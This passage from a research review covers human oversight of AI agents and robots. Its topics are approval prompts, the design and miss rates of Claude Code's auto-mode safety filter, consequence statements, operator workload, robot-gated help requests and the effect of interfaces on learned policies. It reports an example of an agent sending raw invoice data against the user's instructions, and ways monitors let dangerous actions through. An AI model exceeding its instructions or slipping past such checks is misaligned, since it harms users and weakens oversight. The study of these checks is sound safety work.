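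### Asking less often

The simplest way to reduce prompts is to combine them. Users can approve a plan instead of each step, and some Magentic-UI users wanted the agent to ask several questions in one interruption. However, He and colleagues' trip task shows that an agent can still take bad actions when its plan is good.

Standing permissions also reduce the number of prompts, but people often make them too broad. Anthropic found that about half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had created rules that approve some commands automatically. Many of these rules let the agent run any Python program, and a Python program can do almost anything. The system tested in *Options, Not Clicks* lets users set limits, such as allowing email only to addresses at one company. Users granted limited permissions 3.5 times as often with this system as with ordinary prompts.

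Basing approval requests on risk lets the operator focus on actions that could do harm. Magentic-UI's developers label each type of action by whether it can be undone. Scrolling a page never needs approval, uploading a file always does, and a language model determines whether a mouse click does. Half of the 12 study participants thought adding an item to a shopping cart did not need approval, while several wanted to approve payments.

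Claude Code's auto mode goes further and replaces most human approvals:

1. Reading files and editing files inside the project go ahead without a check.
2. For most other actions, a fast filter looks at what the user has asked for and at the agent's commands. It doesn't see the agent's explanations, which might persuade it to allow something dangerous.
3. If the filter objects, a slower check reconsiders the action.
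4. If that check also objects, the agent has to find another way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the decision goes to the user.

The fast filter alone blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions, and adding the second check reduced this to 0.4%. But it also raised the share of dangerous actions that got through from 6.6% to 17%, in a sample of 52 real attempts by agents. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the software recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a request to "clean up" some work doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite the work's history.

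Auto mode blocked 89% of the commands from the test with 1,053 people. Anthropic made it the default for many users in August 2026, but still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Auto mode seems clearly safer than habitual clicking, but Anthropic acknowledges that it may be less safe for someone who reads every command carefully.

A refusal, like a veto on a robot's movement, gives the agent very little information. Several Magentic-UI users wanted to be able to suggest an alternative, not just accept or reject. Salerno and colleagues recommend letting users specify whether they are refusing one action or the whole approach.

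### Showing what an action will do

A command can look harmless when the problem lies in an earlier step. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni et al., 2026) describes a user who wants to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice data into a file, then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient and the file name are both fine, so nothing in the approval prompt gives the user a reason to refuse.

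One study tested four kinds of prompt on 80 volunteers, 20 per prompt. Each volunteer judged 12 requests, half of which broke the user's instructions. The first prompt briefly described the action, and the second added its exact details. The third also showed the user's original instructions and a log of everything the agent had done. The fourth contained the same facts as the third but combined them to state the consequence, for example that the agent had built the attachment from raw invoice rows.

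| Measure | Brief description | Exact details | Full log | Consequence statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe requests approved | 55.0% | 43.3% | 32.5% | 24.2% |
| Harmless requests approved | 91.7% | 90.0% | 87.5% | 85.8% |
| Median time per decision | 16.3 s | 23.4 s | 38.6 s | 33.2 s |
| Workload (0–100) | 27.3 | 31.6 | 44.3 | 43.0 |

Better information cut unsafe approvals by more than half but doubled the time per decision. The advantage of the consequence statement over the full log is uncertain, because the 95% interval for the difference runs from 20 points fewer unsafe approvals to 4 points more. Half of the requests participants saw were unsafe, which would keep people alert. In ordinary use such requests are rare, and people might learn to skip the consequence statement too.

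Summaries can also make people too confident. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built a display that listed a task's requirements, marked whether the agent had met each one, and stated the assumptions it had made. Another 12 people judged whether answers were correct, sometimes with this display and sometimes with the ordinary record of the agent's actions. With the new display, they identified wrong answers faster (in 230 seconds on average, versus 271), but their overall accuracy hardly changed (77% versus 73%). They were also more confident when they accepted a wrong answer (4.8 versus 3.6 on a scale from 1 to 7).

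The researchers prepared the display by hand from the agent's record. If the record wrongly stated that the agent had met a requirement, the display showed a green tick. Hossain and colleagues avoid this by building their consequence statements from logged actions and ignoring the agent's description of them. In a separate test, their software detected 89% of 120 violations. The other 11% would not appear in the statement, so a person who relied on it would have little reason to look further.

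## What oversight costs the operator

Overseeing an agent takes effort even when nothing goes wrong, which is most of the time. An interface that makes corrections easier reduces only part of that effort.

### Four separate costs

| Cost | What the operator does | Does it grow with the number of dimensions? |
|---|---|---|
| Watching | Follows what the agent is doing | Not much, if the result is easy to see |
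| Deciding when to act | Judges whether the agent will recover by itself | Not much; it depends on how predictable the agent is |
| Working out the correction | Finds what is wrong and what should happen instead | Yes, if the operator has to think about separate joints |
| Executing the correction | Enters it through the device | Yes, unless software fills in the missing numbers |

An operator who watches a feeding arm looks at the fork, so an extra joint doesn't make the arm harder to watch. Fingers are harder to watch because they hide one another, and a slipping pen may move only a few millimetres before it falls. How hard it is to work out a correction depends on how the operator has to express it. Saying "lower the fork" is easier than repositioning finger joints one at a time because the operator doesn't have to think about any joints.

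Suppose an operator watches a robot for ten minutes and makes five corrections of six seconds each. The corrections take 30 of the 600 seconds. An interface that halves the time for each correction saves 15 seconds, or 2.5% of the session. Making corrections may be the hardest part of the job, but the operator still has to pay attention for the other nine and a half minutes.

### Knowing when to step in

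Operators need knowledge of the agent to decide when to act. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026) had 27 people supervise a simulated robot as it explored four tunnels. The robot moved the same way for everyone, and in every tunnel it eventually got stuck at a place the researchers had chosen. Each person could help it once per tunnel by placing a waypoint on the map.

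The 11 novices stepped in significantly earlier than the 11 people with moderate experience and the five with a lot. Novices reacted to obvious signs, such as the robot stalling or coming close to a wall. People who knew the robot gave it more time to free itself, and Korkmaz and Bıyık's model of interventions leaves out this waiting. The differences are less certain than reported, because the analysis seems to treat each person's four runs as independent.

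Stepping in early is safer if the robot could do damage, but it may be unnecessary work for the operator if the robot could only waste time.

An operator can step in at the right time and still make a poor correction. In *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people familiar with teleoperation supervised simulated robots through about 2,000 attempts at three tasks. They tended to step in when progress stalled, but their action was better than the one the robot had been about to take in only 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections, according to a reference estimate of each action's value.

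### How researchers measure load

The simplest way to measure load is to ask people how hard they worked. Researchers can also give them a secondary task, such as tapping a rhythm, and see whether they do it worse when the main task gets harder. Physiological measures include pupil size, heart rate and the skin's electrical conductance, which rises with sweating. Researchers can also infer load from how well or how fast people do the main task. *Teleoperation of Humanoid Robots* (2023), a survey, recommends combining methods to measure mental workload.

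Methods of assessing workload often disagree. *Performance metrics outperform physiological indicators in robotic teleoperation workload assessment* (Odoh, Landowska and colleagues, 2024) tested several of them on 35 people, most of whom had little experience of teleoperation. Participants held a seven-joint leader arm and watched two camera views of an identical arm behind a curtain. They moved a ring back and forth along a wire for 60 seconds at a time, without letting the ring touch the wire.

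Meanwhile, participants listened to a series of digits and said whether each one matched the digit one, two or three places earlier. In the easiest version, they answered "yes" to every digit. Remembering digits takes no physical effort, so the researchers could raise the mental load without changing the physical task. Participants also did the memory task without moving the robot.

| Measure | Did it differ between teleoperating and standing still? | Did it change with a harder memory task during teleoperation? |
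|---|---|---|
| Ratings of mental load | Yes | Yes |
| Robot's speed, power and energy use | – | Yes |
| Contact with the wire, and smoothness of motion | – | No |
| Pulse rate and skin conductance | Slightly | No |
| Brain imaging | Only at one level of the memory task | No clear change |

The brain imaging used infrared light to measure blood oxygen behind the forehead. It distinguished some levels of the memory task when people stood still, but not when they were also moving the robot. Odoh and colleagues suggest that movement may have disturbed the signal, or that the method can't distinguish between high levels of load.

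People slowed down as the memory task got harder. The robot's average speed fell from 3.6 to 3.0 cm a second between the easiest and hardest versions, and its average power fell from 1.93 to 1.45 watts. People did not touch the wire more often, so they seem to have slowed down to stay accurate.

These are differences between averages, and individual trials varied a lot. The drop in speed was only about a third of a standard deviation, so nobody could tell from one slow minute that a particular operator was overloaded. Slow movement can also mean caution. A more basic problem for oversight is that the robot's speed can indicate the operator's load only while the operator is driving, not while the operator is watching a policy at work.

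Ratings also have weaknesses. In the same experiment, people rated the physical load higher with the hardest memory task than with the easiest, although the movements were the same. So an interface that reduces mental effort may also get better ratings for physical effort, even if the physical work is unchanged. Odoh and colleagues used three single ratings from 1 to 5 because the full NASA-TLX would have taken too long between trials.

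*Toward Human-in-the-Loop Robot Failure Recovery* (2026) warns that a short trial with few actions may be one that failed early. An interface that makes people give up sooner would therefore look efficient if judged by trial length and number of actions.

### What a total score can hide

The overall NASA-TLX score combines six scales that may move in opposite directions. If a new interface lowers mental demand from 70 to 40 but raises frustration from 20 to 50, and the other four ratings stay the same, the unweighted average doesn't change. Aoki and Itadera found a similar trade-off between a VR controller, which was more physically demanding, and a 3D mouse, which was more frustrating.

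Weighting can completely hide a change in a rating. In the worked example from the first section, physical demand had a weight of 0, so its rating could rise from 10 to 90 and the overall score would still be 66, as long as the weights stayed the same.

A change in total workload can also come from only some of the scales. In *A Vision Based Framework Integrating Attention and Action Cues* (2026), ten people did assembly tasks of increasing difficulty alongside a robot. Their overall workload rose, mostly from mental demand and time pressure, while physical demand and perceived performance did not change significantly.

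*Mediating Human-Swarm Interactions Through a Robot Helper* (2026) tested an interface for steering a group of robots through a single helper robot. Average workload fell from 11.87 to 9.66 on a 21-point scale. The researchers suggest that the helper may have reduced mental demand and effort but not time pressure, because the time limits were the same. Of the four costs, the helper reduced that of execution, but operators still had to watch the group's shape and decide when to change commands.

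One solution is to measure different kinds of load separately from the start. *Multimodal Physiological Assessment of Contact-Rich Physical Human-Robot Interaction Under Varying Environmental Conditions* (2026) uses muscle activity for physical load, pupil size for mental load and skin conductance for bodily arousal. Given Odoh and colleagues' results, using pupil size or skin conductance without also asking people how they feel would be risky.

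### Correcting an agent instead of doing the whole task

If an agent can do most of a task, correcting it should be less work than doing it all by hand. *Human-AI Collaboration in Real-World Complex Environment with Reinforcement Learning* (Islam, Das and colleagues, 2023) tested this with a simulation in which five drones protect an airport from an intruder. In the first round, participants steered all five drones by placing waypoints on a map. In the second, trained software flew the drones and participants corrected it when necessary. Each round had 30 to 40 games, and participants filled in the NASA-TLX workload questionnaire after each.

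Correcting was significantly less demanding than full control on every scale except physical demand, and the difference was largest for mental demand. If each first-round rating is paired with each second-round rating, full control is the more mentally demanding in about 93% of pairs. Frustration and effort were also clearly lower with corrections, and people felt they performed better.

Only 11 of the 30 people who agreed to take part finished the study, and the other 19 may include those who found it most tiring. Everyone also did the full demonstrations first, so they had more practice by the time they made corrections. Each drone could only turn left or right, so its action was a single number. The study supports the idea that a competent agent saves its operator work, but it doesn't show how that saving changes when actions have more dimensions.

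Shared control can also reduce the load people report. In *Effects of Shared Control on Cognitive Load and Trust* (Pan, Eden and colleagues, 2024), 24 people used a handle to make a seven-joint robot arm follow a target moving along a curved path, in ten-second rounds. The software blended their input with the robot's own commands, and the robot's share $\alpha$ was either low (0 or 0.2) or high (0.6 or 0.8). While steering, they tapped a rhythm from memory on a keyboard, and an eye tracker recorded their pupils. The researchers analysed the rounds with $\alpha = 0.2$ and $\alpha = 0.8$.

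| Measure | Effect of more robot control |
|---|---|
| Distance from the target | Fell from 2.16 to 0.83 cm |
| NASA-TLX workload | Significantly lower |
| Trust in the robot | Significantly higher |
| Errors in the tapped rhythm | No significant change |
| Pupil measure | No significant change |

People reported less load, but neither objective measure confirmed it. Pan and colleagues don't know which measure is right. They note that the questionnaire covers a whole round, while the eye tracker takes 40 readings a second, so the measures may capture different things. They expected the relationship between load and trust to depend on the robot's share of control, but found no significant interaction.

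Another possibility is that people tried less hard. If the robot's own commands were exact, the remaining error is the operator's error multiplied by $1-\alpha$. The operators' commands would then have been about 2.7 cm off target with $\alpha = 0.2$ (2.16 / 0.8) and 4.2 cm off with $\alpha = 0.8$ (0.83 / 0.2). This calculation overstates the difference if the arm lagged behind its commands, but it suggests that people steered less carefully when the robot did more.

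That would be sensible here because the robot knew the path and followed it accurately, but Pan and colleagues recommend also testing robots that make mistakes.

### Load during the corrections themselves

Most workload studies cover continuous control, but *BlenDAgger* (Smith, Sun and colleagues, 2026) measured the workload of correcting a policy. During a correction, its method takes a weighted average of the operator's action and the policy's, whereas HG-DAgger gives the operator full control. The operator's weight increases when they push harder, when they disagree with the policy, and when the policy is in an unfamiliar situation.

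Fourteen novices used a 3D mouse to correct a real six-joint arm. Half of the tasks were putting a can in a cupboard, and the rest were scooping almonds into a bag. Each person completed ten trials with blending and ten with HG-DAgger, and the order varied between people.

With blending, people finished successful trials sooner and spent fewer steps intervening. The evidence for these effects was strong, with the data about 13 and 20 times as likely if the methods differed as if they didn't. For NASA-TLX workload, the corresponding figure was 0.54, which Smith and colleagues count as inconclusive. The study also did not show that blending made people clearer about when to correct the robot or more willing to do so.

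A study of 14 people could easily miss a modest difference in workload. But you would also expect this result if blending makes corrections quicker to execute without changing how much people have to watch and decide.

### Letting the agent ask for help

Human-gated methods such as HG-DAgger require the operator to watch all the time. In an agent-gated system, which roboticists usually call robot-gated, the software alerts the operator when it needs help, and the operator can do something else between alerts. The software needs one rule for when to send an alert and another for when to take control back.

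LazyDAgger is designed to limit how often control passes between the agent and the operator. It learns to predict how far the operator's action would differ from the agent's, and gives the operator control when the predicted difference is above a threshold. Control returns to the agent only when the actual difference falls below a lower threshold. If both thresholds were 0.5 and the difference hovered between 0.45 and 0.55, control would keep passing back and forth. With a lower threshold of 0.1, the operator would stay in control until the two actions nearly matched. This saves the operator the effort of repeated handovers, though each period in control may last longer.

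ThriftyDAgger calls in the operator when a situation is new or risky. A situation counts as new if several trained copies of the policy disagree about what to do, and as risky if the agent seems unlikely to finish the task from there. The designer chooses roughly how often this should happen, and the software sets its thresholds to match. The operator's workload is therefore predictable, but the right workload depends on how good the agent is, which changes during training.

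Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism*, propose a rule that learns when a person would step in. Their method (AIM) works as follows:

1. The operator watches the agent for one or two runs and corrects it as in HG-DAgger.
2. The software trains a network to score actions. In situations where the operator intervened, the operator's action gets −1. The agent's own action gets +1 if it differs from the operator's by more than a threshold.
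3. Temporal-difference learning spreads these scores to earlier steps, as in PVP, so a high score can warn of trouble ahead.
4. The agent asks for help when its action scores higher than about 95% of those it would take in the situations it has already visited.
5. It takes control back when its action is close enough to the operator's.

As the agent learns to act like the operator, fewer of its actions get +1 and it asks for help less often. Cai and colleagues compared the methods in a driving simulator, allowing each about 2,000 steps of the expert's attention. Every step counted toward this limit for the human-gated methods, because the expert had to watch them all, while only the steps where the expert was in control counted for the agent-gated methods. EnsembleDAgger is a simpler method in which the agent asks for help whenever copies of its policy disagree by more than a fixed amount.

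| Method | Who decides | Total steps driven | Success rate afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | Expert | 2,000 | 61% |
| PVP | Expert | 2,000 | 62% |
| EnsembleDAgger | Agent | 3,600 | 60% |
| ThriftyDAgger | Agent | 9,500 | 58% |
| AIM | Agent | 7,700 | 82% |

ThriftyDAgger needed the expert for 21% of its steps and AIM for 24%, so AIM's advantage in this test came from better-timed requests rather than fewer requests. In a simpler game about finding a way through four rooms, AIM's requests were both better timed and less frequent. It needed the expert for 9% of its steps and succeeded 63% of the time, compared with 27% and 42% for ThriftyDAgger.

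No people took part. The expert was a trained network, which responded instantly and could not get bored or distracted. Counting only the steps under the expert's control also leaves out the effort of waiting to be called. The driving agent set only two numbers, steering and acceleration. Comparing actions is harder when a hand can grip an object well in many different ways.

### Alerts with real people

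A robot that asks for help can reduce the load on real operators too. In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026) had 20 people supervise a four-legged robot as it explored an outdoor area and, at the same time, check pictures of objects it had detected. Each person did three ten-minute sessions in random order: one without alerts, one with alerts from fixed rules, and one with alerts from a learned policy.

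The fixed rules raised an alert if the robot moved less than 4 cm in 12 seconds or explored nothing new for 10 seconds. The learned policy also estimated whether help would be useful. It was trained to predict how much progress the robot would make alone and how much it would make after an intervention.

| Measure | No alerts | Fixed rules | Learned alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workload (NASA-TLX) | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |
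| Area explored | 569 m² | 596 m² | 678 m² |
| Alerts per session | – | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Alerts followed by a useful intervention | – | 47% | 63% |
| Time from alert to recovery | – | 14.0 s | 11.0 s |

Workload was significantly lower with learned alerts than in either of the other sessions. Participants said alerts helped most when they were busy with the pictures, because the alerts reminded them to return to the robot. The difference in recovery time was not statistically significant, and participants did not rate the learned alerts as more useful or trust the robot more.

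This is better evidence than a simulation can give, but most participants were novices, and a robot that gets stuck outdoors is an easy case because it usually stays where it is until someone helps. Lack of progress is also a poor warning sign for a robot moving quickly towards the wrong object.

### When the agent doesn't ask

An agent-gated system fails silently if the software doesn't detect the problem. In one of Cai and colleagues' examples, a car in front of the agent turned sharply and a person would have intervened. The copies of the policy still agreed, so a rule based on disagreement didn't trigger a request for help. Later, the same rule triggered a request on a curve that the agent could already handle. Copies trained on the same data can all make the same mistake, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right.

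AIM has a different weakness. Its threshold is relative to the agent's own record, so an agent that does badly everywhere would start by asking for help in only about the worst 5% of the situations it has met.

Designers could make the software prompt the operator more often, but false alarms accumulate quickly when failures are rare. Suppose a robot makes a serious mistake in one minute out of every 100, and an alarm catches 90% of these mistakes but also goes off in 5% of the other minutes. In 1,000 minutes, the robot makes ten mistakes. The alarm catches nine, and nobody is watching for the one it misses. It also goes off wrongly about 50 times, so only about 15% of alarms are real. People who get used to false alarms may start dismissing them, much as users of coding agents approve requests by habit.

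Agent-gated control therefore suits tasks where the operator can repair failures later. If a missed failure could injure someone, a person should still supervise the robot even though it sends alerts. Jiang, Sikka and colleagues also conclude that operators need both the freedom to intervene and a robot that can request help.

### One operator, several agents

If agents ask for help, one person can oversee several of them. Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich called the number that one person can manage the fan-out, and estimated it as

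$$\text{fan-out} = \frac{\text{neglect time}}{\text{interaction time}} + 1$$

Neglect time is how long an agent works acceptably without attention, and interaction time is how long the operator needs to get it going again. If a robot can work alone for 60 seconds and then needs 15 seconds of help, the operator can help four others while it works. The fan-out, or the number of robots one operator can manage, is therefore 60/15 + 1 = 5.

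Action dimension affects fan-out mainly through interaction time. If a correction takes 30 seconds because the operator has to adjust many fingers, fan-out falls to 3. Neglect time matters just as much. If a hand can drop its tool within three seconds of going wrong and needs 15 seconds of help, its fan-out is 1.2, so it needs its own operator.

The outdoor robot gives a rough idea of how far better alerts could raise fan-out. With fixed rules, an alert came every 35 seconds on average and recovery took 14 seconds, which gives a fan-out of about 2.5. With learned alerts, the interval rose to 56 seconds and recovery took 11 seconds, which raises fan-out to about 5. These estimates are only illustrative because each person supervised one robot, some alerts needed no response, and the recovery times are uncertain.

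The formula is also optimistic because it assumes that only one robot needs help at a time. If two need help at once, one has to wait. The formula also leaves out the time people need to understand a robot they haven't been watching. If that takes ten seconds, the 15-second interaction becomes 25 seconds and the fan-out drops from 5 to 3.4.

### Lapses of attention and slow returns

An operator assigned to a single robot can avoid this delay only by paying continuous attention. In the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a pointer moving in steps around a blank dial for two hours and report the occasional double step. They missed more double steps after the first half hour. Overseeing a good policy is a similar task, and the moments that need correction become rarer as the policy improves.

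Few studies of robot corrections last long enough to show this effect. The sessions with the outdoor robot lasted ten minutes each, and Pan and colleagues' trials lasted ten seconds. An interface that works well in a short test may do worse after three uneventful hours, when the operator has to notice the problem, recall what the robot was doing and remember how the controls work.

When a robot asks for help, the operator still has to go through these steps. The operator knows that something is wrong but has to understand the situation quickly, without having seen what led to it. The robot can make this easier by stopping in a safe position before it asks, or by showing the last few seconds on video, but there is no time for either if an object is already slipping from its fingers.

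## How the interface affects what the agent learns

An operator can complete a task comfortably and still produce recordings that a policy learns badly from. In *How to Train Your Robots?*, Li, Cui and Sadigh (2025) describe each recorded action as what the person would have done, modified by the device. For example, a joystick makes straight-line motion easy, so the recordings may contain more of it than the person would otherwise have chosen. The policy then learns the effects of the device along with the operator's skill.

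### Faults that end up in the data

| Fault | How an interface can cause it | What the policy may learn |
|---|---|---|
| Jerky motion | The controls lag or are hard to aim | To overshoot and swing back |
| Segmented motion | The operator moves one axis or one part of the robot at a time | To move parts separately that should move together |
| Missing dimensions | The device can't turn the gripper | Never to turn the gripper |
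| Hesitation | The operator pauses to find a mode or judge a distance | To stop where nothing is wrong |
| Late intervention | The operator needs time to reach the device | To repeat the mistakes made just before the takeover |
| Distant correction | The operator takes over and follows a different plan | Two conflicting plans for one situation |

Some of these faults come from people adapting to the controls. Kelly and colleagues warn that if a driver overcorrects because the controls seem to lag, the policy may learn behavior quite different from the driver's normal steering.

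*The Role of Embodiment in Intuitive Whole-Body Teleoperation for Mobile Manipulation* (2025) compared two controllers for a robot with an arm on a mobile base. The researchers recorded 50 demonstrations of opening a drawer with each controller. The policy trained on demonstrations from the controller that coordinated the base and the arm succeeded in four of five trials. The policy trained on demonstrations from the other controller, which didn't coordinate them, failed every trial, possibly because the demonstrated motion was segmented. The researchers don't consider five trials statistically representative.

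The operator may also react to something the policy can't observe. If people slow down when a robot's fingertip nears an edge, but the policy's input doesn't show the fingertip's shape, their changes of speed look random given that input. *What Novice Operators See Changes What the Policy Learns* (2026) describes this as a way for consistent demonstrations to appear inconsistent.

### Demonstrating with three devices

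Li, Cui and Sadigh tested how much the device matters by training policies on data from hand guidance, a VR controller and a 3D mouse. One person practised equally with all three, then recorded 100 demonstrations per device for each of three tasks, switching devices every ten demonstrations. The researchers trained the same kind of diffusion policy on each set and ran 20 trials per policy, half in conditions outside the training data.

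Hand guidance produced the best policies for opening a drawer and for turning a glass upside down. It did poorly on the third task, pressing the pump on a hand sanitiser bottle, because the recordings contained positions but not forces. The arm behaves like a spring, as in CR-DAgger, so it presses on a surface only if the software commands a position beyond that surface. When a person pushes the arm down by hand, the recording contains only where the arm was, so replaying it produces almost no force.

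The researchers had no force sensor, so they added the error from the first replay to the commands for the second. The robot then dispensed the sanitiser, but the recorded commands were very jerky.

They also measured how consistent the recorded actions were. For each step, they found the steps with the most similar arm positions and calculated how far its action differed from the average action in those steps. Hand guidance gave more consistent actions on the drawer and glass tasks, while both kinds of teleoperation covered a wider range of positions. Consistent actions are easier for the policy to copy, and a wider range of positions gives it examples of what to do when it drifts off course.

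Mixing a few hand-guided demonstrations with more from the VR controller combined the advantages of both. On the drawer and glass tasks, the best policies trained on mixed data succeeded 20% more often on average than those trained on data from one device. On the glass task alone, however, 100 mixed demonstrations gave 75% success and 100 hand-guided ones gave 70%, a difference of one trial in 20.

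Twelve students also tried all three devices. They rated hand guidance the least mentally demanding and least frustrating, but also the most physically demanding, and most would choose teleoperation to collect a large dataset. That choice makes sense given the effort of moving an arm by hand for hours, but teleoperation would have given worse data for two of the three tasks.

The device that people operate best can produce the worst policy. Zhou and colleagues found that people succeeded more often, and with less effort, with a VR controller than with a 3D mouse. In *Hand2Robot* (2026), three adults who had never used either device recorded 20 demonstrations with each. Policies trained on the VR controller data succeeded 12.2% of the time, compared with 45.6% for the 3D mouse data and 86.7% for recordings of their bare hands converted into robot motion. Three people are too few to rank the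 devices, and the two studies used different robots and tasks, but operator success is not a safe substitute for testing the policy.

### Two versions of one wearable interface

In *From Wearable Interfaces to Dexterous Policies*, Tian, Xu and colleagues (2026) changed a single device, an exoskeleton worn on the hand, and measured both the operators' experience and the trained policies. The exoskeleton records finger movements for a robot hand with 12 degrees of freedom, and touch sensors on three fingertips record contact with objects.

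In the original version, the plastic around each sensor stuck out about 5.5 mm past it, so the plastic could touch an object before the sensor did. The revised version made the plastic and sensor nearly level, gave the fingers more room, reshaped the thumb and cut the weight from 994 to 839 grams. The sensors and the software that converts finger movements into robot commands stayed the same.

Twenty people used both versions in random order without knowing which was new. Average physical demand fell from 11.0 to 7.5 on a 20-point scale, and comfort rose from 2.0 to 3.5 out of 5. Mental demand and frustration did not change significantly.

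The recordings also changed. In those of people twisting a lid, the average point of contact on the thumb sensor shifted by 8.6 mm. In those of people opening an egg carton, the index finger's sensor registered contact 18% of the time, up from 9%.

The researchers then trained policies on equal numbers of demonstrations from each version, 341 for the lid and 252 for the carton. Some policies received only a yes-or-no contact signal from each fingertip. Others received a map of where contact occurred and the total force. The table shows each policy's success rate over 20 trials.

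| Touch information | Lid, original | Lid, revised | Carton, original | Carton, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no for each finger | 15% | 40% | 40% | 60% |
| Location and force | 35% | 55% | 65% | 80% |

Across all four comparisons, the revised interface raised success from 39% to 59%, a statistically significant increase. Averaged over the two tasks, the revised interface alone or better touch information alone raised success from 27.5% to 50%, and the two together raised it to 67.5%. The revised interface therefore still helped when touch information was better.

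Comfort and data quality improved together here, but that doesn't mean comfort improved the policies. The plastic around the sensors could have spoiled the data even if nobody had found it uncomfortable. Tian and colleagues changed several parts at once, so they can't tell which one mattered. They also trained only one policy per condition, and another training run might have given somewhat different results.

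### Correcting with three devices

These comparisons used demonstrations, whereas Yan, Gongye and colleagues (2026) tested corrections in *Human-Robot Copilot for Data-Efficient Imitation Learning*. They trained a policy on 25 demonstrations, then collected 25 corrections with each of three interfaces: a keyboard, a VR controller and a leader arm that followed the robot while the policy was in control. They retrained the policy separately on each set of corrections. For comparison, they trained a policy on 25 extra full demonstrations. Each success rate comes from 50 trials, and the times are for collecting the extra data.

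| Extra data | Sorting cubes | Time | Placing a disk on a peg | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24% | – | 54% | – |
| Full demonstrations | 40% | 1,233 s | 60% | 474 s |
| Keyboard corrections | 48% | 335 s | 66% | 261 s |
| VR corrections | 62% | 267 s | 74% | 333 s |
| Leader-arm corrections | 64% | 253 s | 86% | 227 s |

The leader arm's advantage over the keyboard on the peg task is unlikely to be due to chance, but the other differences between devices could be. VR corrections took longer to collect than keyboard corrections on that task but produced a policy that did at least as well, so choosing the fastest device would not necessarily have given the best policy.

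The leader arm also let the operator change the scale of movement. When the robot moved twice as far as the leader, the operator reached the peg quickly but overshot and swung back, with a typical sideways error of 6.5 mm. When the robot moved half as far, the approach was smooth and the error was 2.4 mm. The disk's hole was only 2 mm wider than the peg, and at the default scale the operator placed the disk about 40% of the time.

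A correction has to work the first time because it is hard to recreate the exact situation in which a policy went wrong, whereas someone recording demonstrations can discard a failure and start again. Yan and colleagues also recommend that operators refine the policy's current approach to the task rather than introduce a new one, because their type of policy couldn't represent two different solutions. In the HandITL tests, too, small adjustments generally gave better training data than full takeovers.

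### Giving corrections more weight

Researchers can also compensate for flaws in the data when they train the policy. HG-DAgger trains on the operator's actions and discards the policy's own. Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues argue in *Human-in-the-Loop Imitation Learning using Remote Teleoperation* (2020) that training this way can change the policy so much that it starts making new mistakes. They keep the policy's actions but give each correction more weight in training.

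In one study, operators watched a simulated arm in a web browser and took over by holding a button on a smartphone and moving the phone. They tended to step in near what the researchers called bottlenecks, such as fitting a rod into a ring, where only a precise series of actions works. A correction therefore shows the agent how to get through a bottleneck, and its timing shows where precision matters.

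If $|D_I|$ is the number of steps under the operator's control and $|D_R|$ is the number of other steps, each step of a correction counts

$$\alpha = \frac{|D_R|}{|D_I|}$$

times as much as any other step. Corrections then make up half of what the policy learns from, however rare they are.

*Robot Learning on the Job* (Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues, 2022) extends this idea in a system called Sirius. Sirius also gives corrections half the total weight, but it ignores the 15 steps before each intervention because the operator took about two seconds to react, and the robot was probably already making the mistake during that time. Demonstrations get a share of the weight equal to their share of the data, and the policy's remaining steps get the rest. Each step's weight is its group's share of the total weight divided by the group's share of the data.

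Suppose a dataset has 1,000 steps and the operator intervened ten times, for ten steps each. The table shows how much each group would count in training.

| Group | Steps | HG-DAgger | Mandlekar and colleagues | Sirius | Weight per step in Sirius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 250 | 71% | 14% | 25% | 1 |
| Policy acting normally | 500 | 0% | 28% | 25% | 0.5 |
| Policy just before interventions | 150 | 0% | 8% | 0% | 0 |
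| Corrections | 100 | 29% | 50% | 50% | 5 |

On the rod task, a policy trained with Mandlekar and colleagues' weighted method succeeded 87.3% of the time, compared with 75.3% for HG-DAgger and 76.7% for a policy trained on the same amount of human data from full demonstrations. Keeping the policy's own steps in the training data without reweighting the data gave 74.7%. On a coffee-machine task with three operators, success rates averaged 87.5% for the weighted method, 69.6% for HG-DAgger and 64.9% for full demonstrations.

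The researchers also applied their weighting to the data collected for HG-DAgger. Success was 87.3% on the rod task and 85.6% on the coffee task, about the same as with their own data. The gain therefore came mainly from how the method used the corrections.

Sirius had success rates 8% higher in simulation and 27% higher on real robots than the best earlier methods. In simulation, it performed best when corrections had half the total weight in training. With less weight, the corrections were underused, and with more, the data probably had too little variety. Liu and colleagues could delete about 85% of one dataset without losing performance, as long as they deleted the attempts with the fewest interventions.

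All the corrections in Sirius came from one person with a 3D mouse, so the two-second reaction time may not suit other people or devices. If an operator needed five seconds to notice a problem and find the controller, the robot would take about 37 steps in that time. Sirius would ignore only the last 15, and the policy would learn from the other 22 as if they were normal behaviour. Weighting also can't improve a clumsy correction. In the example, a pointless pause in a correction counts five times as much as one in a demonstration.

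### Improving on the operator's actions

Reinforcement learning can avoid copying such pauses because it judges actions by their results. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, describe a system called HIL-SERL, which works as follows:

1. A person controls the robot to collect pictures of success and failure, which takes about five minutes. The researchers train a classifier on these pictures, and it later gives the robot a reward of 1 for finishing the task and 0 otherwise.
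2. The person records 20 to 30 demonstrations.
3. The robot practises, and the operator takes over with a 3D mouse when it gets stuck or is about to fail.
4. The software stores corrections both with the demonstrations and with the robot's own attempts, and draws half of each training batch from each store. Corrections therefore have extra influence, as in Sirius.
5. The software estimates how much reward each action leads to, and the policy learns to prefer the actions with the highest estimates, whether or not a person ever took them.

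Rewards lose value with time. If they lose 1% per step, a reward of 1 for finishing the task is worth 0.61 after 50 steps and 0.37 after 100. This favors robot behavior that skips the operator's hesitations.

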